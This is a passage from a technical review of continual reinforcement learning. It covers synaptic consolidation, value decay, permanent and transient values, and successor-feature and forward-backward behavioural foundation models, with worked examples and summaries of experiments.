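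Each update has two parts. First, the agent trains the first copy in the usual way:

u₁ ← u₁ − α∇L

Then some liquid flows between neighbouring beakers. If g_k is the width of the tube from beaker k to the next, the flow through it is

f_k = g_k (u_k − u_{k+1})

Each level then changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the beaker's area C_k:

u₁ ← u₁ − f₁/C₁

u_k ← u_k + (f_{k−1} − f_k)/C_k

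The last rule also covers the final copy if the level beyond it is always 0, which makes the final beaker leak slowly.

Suppose a parameter has three copies with areas of 1, 2 and 4. The tubes have widths of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and the last tube is the leak. All three copies had a value of 1 until training on new conditions reduced the first to 0.

| | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
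| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 update, no further training | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| After 10 updates, no further training | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| After 10 updates, if training holds the first copy at 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

When training stops pushing towards a new value, the first copy recovers more than half of its old value in ten updates. If training keeps pushing, the second copy changes fairly quickly, but the third still keeps most of the old value. Each further copy changes about four times more slowly than the one before, so if this pattern held for nine copies, the slowest would take around half a million updates to change substantially.

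Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, applied the model to action values. In one experiment, the reward in a 10 × 10 gridworld switched between two opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. Each entry in the agent's table had three copies. After the first switch, every agent took a long time to find the reward, because it had learned to walk away from that corner. An ordinary Q-learner remained slow after later switches, while the agents with consolidation recovered much faster. Their slower copies still held high values near the corner where the reward had been before. This is good evidence of retention after a change of reward, but it comes from only three runs and doesn't involve successor features.

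Kaplanis and colleagues also trained networks alternately on balancing a pole and catching falling fruit. The ordinary networks often failed to relearn the pole task, while the network with consolidation relearned it quickly every time. Consolidation also stabilised learning on the pole task alone, without a replay buffer, so it can help an agent that never has to return to an earlier task.

### What helped under drift

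Chua and colleagues applied the chain to the parameters of the successor-feature network, using nine copies in their main settings. In both environments, consolidating DQN or TD3 worked better than trying to restore its plasticity. Synaptic consolidation did better than elastic weight consolidation, and the best agent overall combined synaptic consolidation with successor features. Continual backprop generally did not improve on plain TD3, and with the humanoid its performance collapsed completely.

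The Four Rooms experiments also measured how many steps each agent needed to reach a set level of performance. When the slip probability followed a less regular wave or a random process, the agent with consolidated successor features consistently reached that level fastest on its second encounter with the tasks. There was no control agent that skipped the first encounter, so this speed can't be confidently attributed to retention.

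The advantage of successor features over action values depended on the size of the drift. The researchers tested mild (25% of the maximum), moderate (50%) and severe (100%) drift. For the bodies, the maximum was the largest change in mass that didn't make the simulation unstable. The table shows whether consolidating successor features or action values generally gave better results.

| | Mild drift | Moderate drift | Severe drift |
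|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | Successor features | Successor features | Successor features |
| Humanoid | Action values | Successor features | Successor features |
| Half-cheetah | Action values | Successor features | Successor features |
| Walker | Action values | Action values | Successor features |
| Quadruped | Action values | Action values | Successor features |

Successor features alone were not enough. Without consolidation, they learned well with the half-cheetah and walker but not with the two more complex bodies.

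The results also depended on how the mass drifted. When the wave didn't repeat regularly, consolidating action values worked better for the quadruped and humanoid. When the mass followed a random process that tends to return to its average, the two versions performed similarly. Chua and colleagues suggest that successor features perform worse when the mass is less predictable because they are predictions. This explanation is doubtful because, with γ at 0.99, successor features mainly describe the next hundred steps or so, and the mass stayed constant for ten episodes at a time.

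Agents with six or more copies generally learned better than those with fewer, though in Four Rooms nine copies gave no clear benefit over six. The extra parameters alone don't seem to explain the gain. With the humanoid, TD3 and several of its variants did worse than the consolidated agent even after the researchers enlarged them to have more parameters than it had.

Chua and colleagues conclude that stability is the main bottleneck under gradual change, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure plasticity directly. A direct test would compare the already trained network with a fresh one as both train on the same mass. Their runs with the bodies may also have been too short for plasticity to become a problem. The robot that Dohare and colleagues trained with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, while Chua and colleagues' runs ended after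 2 million.

The gain from consolidation may come from more stable learning rather than from remembering earlier masses, since consolidation also stabilised learning on Kaplanis and colleagues' pole task, in which conditions did not change. A run with constant mass would help separate the two effects.

For the walker, humanoid and quadruped, the gain probably doesn't come from separating reward from dynamics. Their reward weights had learning rates of 0.00000001 or less, so even with an update at every step, the weights would usually move by no more than about 0.02 in 2 million steps. The weights therefore stayed close to their starting values, and the network had to learn almost everything about value through ψ. The half-cheetah and Four Rooms, where the rate was 0.001, are better tests of true successor features.

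The method also requires plain gradient descent for the flow between copies, because Adam rescales each update by the size of recent ones. With Adam, slow copies would move about as fast as fast ones, and the chain would lose its range of speeds. The reported settings still list Adam for the ordinary training of the first copy. The agent must also update the copies outside the usual training step, which made it the slowest agent in the comparison.

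### Forgetting on purpose

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, take the opposite approach. They argue that an agent in a changing system should discard old information, because it corrects its values only in the states it visits. Elsewhere, outdated values remain, and a network may also produce wild overestimates. Their method repeatedly picks random states from the whole state space, visited or not, and moves their values towards a baseline b:

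Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + ηb, for every action a

Ordinary learning keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits, while the values of other states approach the baseline b. With η at 0.015, a typical setting in the experiments, 46 updates halve a value's distance to b. In a network, an additional loss on the sampled states serves the same purpose.

Störck and colleagues also work out when forgetting should help. Suppose the agent last corrected a value τ steps ago, with an error of ε, and the true value Q\* changes by at most Δ per step. The old estimate can then be wrong by as much as |ε| + Δτ, while the baseline b is wrong by |Q\* − b|. Their error bound is lowest with complete forgetting if |ε| + Δτ is larger than the baseline's error, and with no forgetting if it is smaller. For example, if ε is 0, Δ is 0.001, the baseline is 0 and the true value is now 0.5, forgetting has the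 better bound after 500 steps. An agent doesn't usually know these quantities, so the researchers use a rate between no forgetting and complete forgetting.

The experiments tested the method in six changing environments, with ten seeds each. In three classic control tasks, a force or a mass gradually decreased. In two versions of a lunar-landing game, the target pad switched at random times. The sixth environment, ChooseBox, is a gridworld where the agent must pick up the correct one of two boxes. The boxes swapped roles three times in 2 million steps, and the agent's observations did not indicate the swaps. The reward for the correct box fell from 10 to 1 during the episode, and the wrong box gave the corresponding penalty.

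The table shows the average return over the whole of training. The base learner is DQN or SAC, a method for continuous actions.

| Environment | Base learner | With value decay | With resetting | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −147.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lunar landing, continuous actions | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
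| Lunar landing, discrete actions | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 24.1 |
| ChooseBox | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the base learner and beat resetting in all six cases. Its average rank among the six methods tested was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant. PPO learns only from fresh experience, so it has no outdated records to unlearn.

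The best result in ChooseBox was a return of 1.6, far below the maximum of 10. Value decay made no difference when the boxes never swapped, so the gain seems to come from adapting to the swaps. Part of the gain may come from exploration. The researchers set the baseline to 5 in this environment, which makes neglected options look attractive and could encourage the agent to try the other box. In the other five environments, value decay also helped when nothing changed, so not all of its benefit there comes from removing outdated values.

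The method needs a way to generate realistic states. For ChooseBox, the researchers could produce any of the 2,016 possible arrangements of the agent and boxes. An agent that learns a large maze from images would usually have no list of possible states.

### When old knowledge is worth keeping

Resetting was a poor remedy in both studies, although they used different versions of it. Their conclusions appear to differ on what an agent should do with knowledge it hasn't used lately, and much of that difference may come from the kind of change each study tested.

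In Chua and colleagues' main experiments, the slip probability and the mass rose and fell in waves, so old knowledge became useful again. In half of Störck and colleagues' environments, a force or mass only decreased, so the early conditions never returned. Their error bound assumes the worst case, in which the true value keeps moving away from the old estimate, but in a regular wave, an estimate one full cycle old can be nearly correct.

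The experiments with swapped rewards fit this explanation less well. Consolidation helped in Four Rooms and forgetting helped in ChooseBox, even though old conditions returned in both. Neither study tested the other's method, so these results don't contradict each other. Both methods might improve on an ordinary learner in the same maze.

The two methods could complement each other in an agent with successor features. When two boxes swap rewards and the floor stays the same, the reward weights become wrong at once, but much of what the agent has learned about movement stays correct. The agent could forget the weights quickly and protect the successor features. Value decay can't treat the two separately because it acts on action values, which combine them. A direct comparison would run both methods under a one-way drift and under a wave of the same speed, then return the agents to an earlier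 condition and measure how fast they recover.

### Permanent and transient values

An earlier method combines keeping and forgetting in one agent. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split each action value into a permanent part and a transient part:

Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

The transient part learns quickly from the temporal-difference error of the sum of the two parts. Every k steps, the agent moves the permanent part a little towards the current sum, then shrinks the transient part's parameters by multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't need to know when the task changes to follow this schedule.

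For tabular values under a fixed policy, with tasks drawn at random, Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part converges to the average of the tasks' values. In the five-cell maze, if the goal is at L2 half the time and at R2 the other half, the average of the best action values is 0.81 for both moves from the junction. The agent then has no preference for either direction, so the permanent part is not a memory of either goal. But it is a good starting point for both, because the transient part only needs to raise one value and lower the other by about 0.09, while an agent that still had the old goal's values would need to change each by 0.17.

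Anand and Precup swapped rewards of 1 and −1 between two goals in a 6 × 6 gridworld every 50 episodes. Over 30 seeds, their agent recovered with fewer samples than Q-learning, whether or not the Q-learner reset its values at each swap. They also tested a neural-network version in JellyBeanWorld, an endless grid of coloured items whose rewards changed every 150,000 steps. It did better than a DQN with a large replay buffer, whose old records had become misleading. It also did better than a DQN with a separate output head for each task, even though that DQN was given the identity of the current task. The researchers think the multi-head DQN's shared layers kept changing until the old heads no longer fitted them, much as stored reward weights stop fitting when the base features change.

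In *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Anand and Precup (2026) used a neural network for the permanent values and a lookup table of observations for the transient ones, so that a correction affects only similar observations. On a small image-based task where the best action changed every 100,000 steps without any signal, this agent adapted faster than the agents that relied on networks alone. Adding elastic weight consolidation or continual backprop to one of those agents made no real difference, so protecting weights may help less after an abrupt change than it did in the drifting environments of Chua and colleagues.

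Neither paper on permanent and transient values tested a steady drift in the dynamics. The 2023 paper names the continuous wear of robot parts as a case for future work.

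## Experiments with agents trained before any reward is given

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent does all its learning before it is given a reward. It trains on recorded transitions without rewards, and researchers then freeze its network. When they specify a reward, the agent computes a short vector from it, which selects one of the policies the network has learned. Researchers call these agents behavioural foundation models.

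A new reward changes only the vector, so it can't erase anything in the network. But tasks may interfere with each other during pretraining because they share one network. Fine-tuning the network afterwards can also cause forgetting.

### One network for many policies

Ordinary successor features describe a single policy. That is why the agent in the five-cell maze was stuck at the junction after the goal moved, even with perfect reward weights. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, gave the network a description of the policy as an extra input. In the version that most zero-shot agents use, this input is the task vector z, which also serves as the reward weights:

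ψ(s, a, z) = expected discounted sum of base features after taking a in s and then following π_z

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises ψ(s, a, z)·z

At the junction of the five-cell maze, an ideal network given the input (0, 1) would output the successor features of the policy that goes right, so going right would be worth 0.9. Nikulski and colleagues describe the general form, which keeps the policy's description separate from the reward weights. An agent can then evaluate several policies on one reward and combine them by generalised policy improvement.

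Simple SF's network also takes the reward weights as an input, but it trains only on the tasks the agent has met. A zero-shot agent trains on randomly drawn vectors z. For each recorded transition and each z, it computes what π_z would do next and reduces the temporal-difference error. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) got better results by correcting only ψ·z instead of all of ψ. Simple SF's value loss also corrects only this product, but a zero-shot agent trains on many different vectors, which keeps it from learning only what matters for one reward.

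To find z for a new reward, the agent fits the rewards of some sample states to their base features by least squares:

z = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of φr)

### Computing a task vector on a ring of cells

A 3 × 3 grid with a blocked centre is a ring of eight cells. Suppose the agent must move one cell clockwise or counterclockwise at every step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Touati and colleagues point out that an agent can learn the best route to any cell on such a ring from two base features, the cosine and sine of each cell's angle, measured here clockwise from north.

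The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the north cell and 0 for entering any other, and it has one sample from each cell. The average of φφᵀ has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the average of φr is (0.125, 0), so z is (0.25, 0).

| Cell | Base features | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| North-east, north-west | (0.71, ±0.71) | 0 | 0.18 |
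| East, west | (0, ±1) | 0 | 0 |
| South-east, south-west | (−0.71, ±0.71) | 0 | −0.18 |
| South | (−1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |

Under the policy for this z, the agent walks to the north cell and then steps back and forth between it and the north-east cell. From the east cell, the successor features are (8.46, 3.72) for moving counterclockwise and (6.14, 4.62) for moving clockwise. Their dot products with z are 2.11 and 1.54, so the agent correctly moves counterclockwise.

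If the goal moves to the south cell, new samples give a z of (−0.25, 0), and the agent at the east cell turns clockwise. If the goal returns to the north cell, the old z restores the old policy exactly.

The predicted reward at the goal is a quarter of the true reward, but the policy is still optimal because the predictions fall steadily with distance from the goal.

### Learning both sets of features together

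Universal successor features need base features from some other source. Forward-backward representations, which *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced, learn both sets at once. The forward network F(s, a, z) describes what follows an action under π_z, and the backward network B(s′) describes how to reach a state. Training adjusts them so that

F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′) ≈ discounted number of arrivals at s′

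where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data at s′. The agent picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, and its task vector is the average of r(s)B(s) over the sample states.

On the ring, B could have eight entries, one per cell. With the goal at north, z is 0.125 in the north entry and 0 elsewhere. From the east cell, the discounted number of arrivals at north is 4.74 for moving counterclockwise and 3.84 for moving clockwise. The corresponding entries of F are eight times as large, because each cell has an eighth of the data. Multiplying them by 0.125 gives 4.74 and 3.84 again, the exact values for the true reward.

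The forward-backward loss can't be minimized by setting everything to zero, unlike the usual successor-feature loss with learned base features. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, in a version whose B describes state-action pairs, exact representations need vectors with at least one entry per pair. They would need at least 16 entries on the ring and 336 in the maze of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues. With shorter vectors, the error in the optimal action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

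This can happen in the two-feature ring. If the north and south cells both give a reward of 1, their features cancel and z is (0, 0). The agent then has no preference between its moves, even next to a goal.

### An early comparison of base features

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with successor features built on ten kinds of base features. They used 13 tasks in four environments: a maze with 20 goals and simulated bodies called walker, cheetah and quadruped. Each method trained on up to three sets of recorded data, with ten random seeds. For the simulated bodies, the agents computed z from 10,000 samples labelled with their rewards, and in the maze they received the goal's location. The researchers scored each agent as a percentage of the return of TD3 trained on the same data with the task's rewards.

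Forward-backward representations averaged 81%. Successor features built on eigenvectors, similar to those of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, came second with 74%, and no other method did consistently well.

In the maze, all the features trained to encode the state failed. Touati and colleagues think this is because the state was already a pair of coordinates, x and y, which could be encoded with little change. A weighted sum of x and y slopes steadily across the maze, so it can't represent a reward at a single point.

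Forward-backward representations don't lead as clearly in more recent results. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods and tested them in ten domains. On the walker tasks, another method, ICVF, scored 619, compared with 400 for forward-backward representations. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, HILP, whose features reflect the number of steps between states, scored 34, compared with 25 for forward-backward representations.

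Base features can also fail before the agent receives any reward. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features trained to predict the next state's features can collapse, which leads to poor zero-shot performance.

### Interference between rewards

During forward-backward (FB) pretraining, the policy for each z depends on F, and the target for F depends on that policy. Zheng and colleagues tested whether training converges in an environment with three states and three actions. After 100,000 updates, the error in the predicted visits was still about 0.04. They then trained one-step FB, a simpler version that describes only the policy that produced the data. Its errors fell to 0.0000001 or less within 40,000 updates.

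One-step FB acts greedily on the values of that one policy, much as the eigenvector agents do with a random walk. In the ten domains, it improved zero-shot performance by 24% on average. The score rose from 246 to 645 on the quadruped tasks but fell from 400 to 379 on the walker tasks. Learning many policies at once therefore seems to reduce performance on average, although the three-state experiment doesn't show whether this is because the policies interfered with each other or because each policy's own learning target kept changing.

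Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. They froze the policies of pretrained agents and searched for the z with the highest *predicted* reward on the pretraining data. If pretraining had worked perfectly, the original z would already have been the best. But the search improved performance by about 10–15% for HILP and for another method, PSM. Interference between tasks or insufficient training could explain this improvement.

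### Interference between mazes

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained each model on data from many mazes. In their 11 × 11 four-room gridworld, the walls and doorways varied, but the agent saw only its coordinates. The training data came from random walks. They tested each agent on three distant goals per maze, with a limit of 100 steps, in the training mazes and in 20 new ones. They also used a continuous maze called PointMass. The table shows success rates.

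| Agent | Four rooms, training mazes | Four rooms, new mazes | PointMass, training mazes | PointMass, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HILP | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Forward-backward with maze label | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

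The ordinary forward-backward agent did only slightly better than random, even in mazes from its training data. Bobrin and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which the model averages the futures that followed each cell in its training data, producing a policy that can send the agent into walls. In a smaller gridworld, most randomly drawn task vectors gave the same best action from a given cell when the agent was trained on each of two layouts separately, but they gave different actions after training on mixed data.

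When an agent received the maze's identity as an extra input, a single model reached 90% of the goals in the training mazes, which suggests that shared weights were not the main problem. Damage from sharing weights can explain at most the 10% of goals that this agent missed. The ordinary agent mostly failed because it could not tell which maze it was in. This resembles the conflict that Kessler and colleagues studied, where the same observation requires different actions.

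Labels don't help in a new maze, where the labelled agent's success rate fell to 0.10. Belief-FB uses a transformer to infer a description of the maze from a reward-free random walk, and gives this description to the forward network. Rotation-FB also draws its training vectors from near the description, so each maze gets its own region of the vector space. Both needed a walk of about 100 steps, a full episode, to work well.

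Bobrin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on lost reward. One term in the bound can't shrink as a model of fixed size covers more mazes, but another can with more data. In practice, training on more mazes helped Belief-FB overall. It improved quickly up to about 25 mazes and then levelled off.

### Losing performance during fine-tuning

Pretrained policies are usually imperfect, so researchers often continue training them once they know the reward. Sikchi and colleagues compared ways of doing this on 64 tasks, 19 with simpler simulated bodies and 45 with a humanoid. They fine-tuned four kinds of pretrained agent for 300 episodes, with five seeds, and measured the change in return from the zero-shot policy.

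The researchers took the usual approach of updating the whole policy network, using TD3 with a newly initialised network to estimate values. Performance dropped sharply at first. The humanoid agents lost their abilities within a few steps and didn't recover quickly. Starting with some experience from the pretrained policy didn't prevent the drop.

Two new methods, ReLA and LoLA, freeze the policy network and change only z, a vector of a few hundred numbers rather than millions. ReLA trains a small network to correct the value estimates for errors in the predicted reward, then adjusts z to increase the corrected estimates. LoLA tries several vectors near the current z from the same starting state and moves z towards those that earn more reward. It can do this only because the simulator can return the agent to any state it has visited.

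LoLA improved steadily in every environment. After 20 episodes, returns were about 10% higher with the simpler bodies and 40% higher with the humanoid. ReLA also improved in most environments, but it moved z much further from its starting point. Its performance dropped noticeably in a point-mass navigation environment, and Sikchi and colleagues call this drop catastrophic forgetting.

That term is misleading here, because the agent lost performance on the task it was currently learning, not on an earlier one. The loss was also completely reversible, since ReLA's actions depend only on z and a frozen network, and restoring the original z would restore the original policy. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the whole policy network.

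Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, found much less benefit from these methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks in which only success brings a reward. ReLA and LoLA received 20 episodes with rewards. BLS, which the paper introduces, improves z using only the labelled samples. The table shows success rates averaged over five kinds of pretrained features.

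| Task | Least squares | ReLA | LoLA | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze | 65.9% | 49.7% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Large ant maze | 43.2% | 19.4% | 36.4% | 53.6% |
| All nine tasks | 28.7% | 20.8% | 27.7% | 35.1% |

On average, 20 episodes of adaptation made the agents worse. Rare rewards may explain much of the difference from the earlier study, since an episode that never reaches the goal provides little information about how to change z.

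Least squares can go wrong because it minimises the total error, which the many unrewarded states dominate. BLS starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states, while staying close to the original predictions. Tu and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most the largest error in predicted reward multiplied by the difference between the states the agent visits and those an optimal agent visits. On the ring, the prediction at the goal is off by 0.75, but the agent visits the same states as an optimal one, so it loses no reward.

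More features don't necessarily help. In the medium ant maze, increasing HILP's features from 50 to 500 reduced the success rate with least squares from 74.3% to 9.2%. The success rate with BLS stayed at about 80% or higher.

### Retention without a sequence of rewards

None of these experiments tests an agent on goal A, then B, then A again, because every task starts from the same pretrained weights. A fully frozen agent would pass that test by construction, since the same samples always give the same z, whatever came in between. The agent could also save one vector per goal, which took 50 to 150 numbers in the experiments of Touati and Bobrin, far fewer than a separate map would need.

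The test would be informative if the agent had to find each goal itself. Most of these studies supply labelled samples or the goal's location, but an agent whose goal has just moved has neither. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025), the agent estimates z from the rewards it receives while acting, and chooses actions that allow for uncertainty about the reward. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026), the agent uses the pretrained policies to explore.

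An agent that finds the new goal but keeps samples from the old one can end up with no preference between the two, as with the mixed replay buffer in the five-cell maze. Testing agents with unannounced changes of goal would show how quickly they discard outdated samples.

Fine-tuned agents need a different test because their weights do change. Sikchi and colleagues didn't report whether an agent fine-tuned on one task could still do the others. *Simple Recipe Works* trained large pretrained robot models that don't use successor features on one task after another, and found little forgetting. But forgetting became severe when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, used a network with only 12 million parameters, or trained all the weights instead of a small added set. A small maze agent may therefore forget more than the large robot models did.

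### The cost of staying frozen

A frozen agent can't correct its mistakes. If its base features can't represent a reward, as when both ends of the two-feature ring give a reward, more experience won't help. The pretraining data must also cover the places where rewards will appear. In the four-room experiments, the recorded random walks covered almost every possible move, which is much harder in a large maze.

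Changing only z can sometimes compensate for new dynamics. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), researchers attached a 4 kg weight to a humanoid robot that had to stand on one leg. The robot became unstable and hit something within 5 seconds with the original z, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with an adjusted one. Changing z works only if the network already contains a suitable policy, and a new wall may require a route that the network never learned.

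Researchers can also freeze only part of the network. *TD-JEPA* (2025) compared fine-tuning a whole pretrained agent with training everything except the layers that encode its observations. Training only the other layers was often sufficient. Freezing the encoder prevents training on the new reward from changing it, but that training can still overwrite what the layers that choose actions learned earlier.
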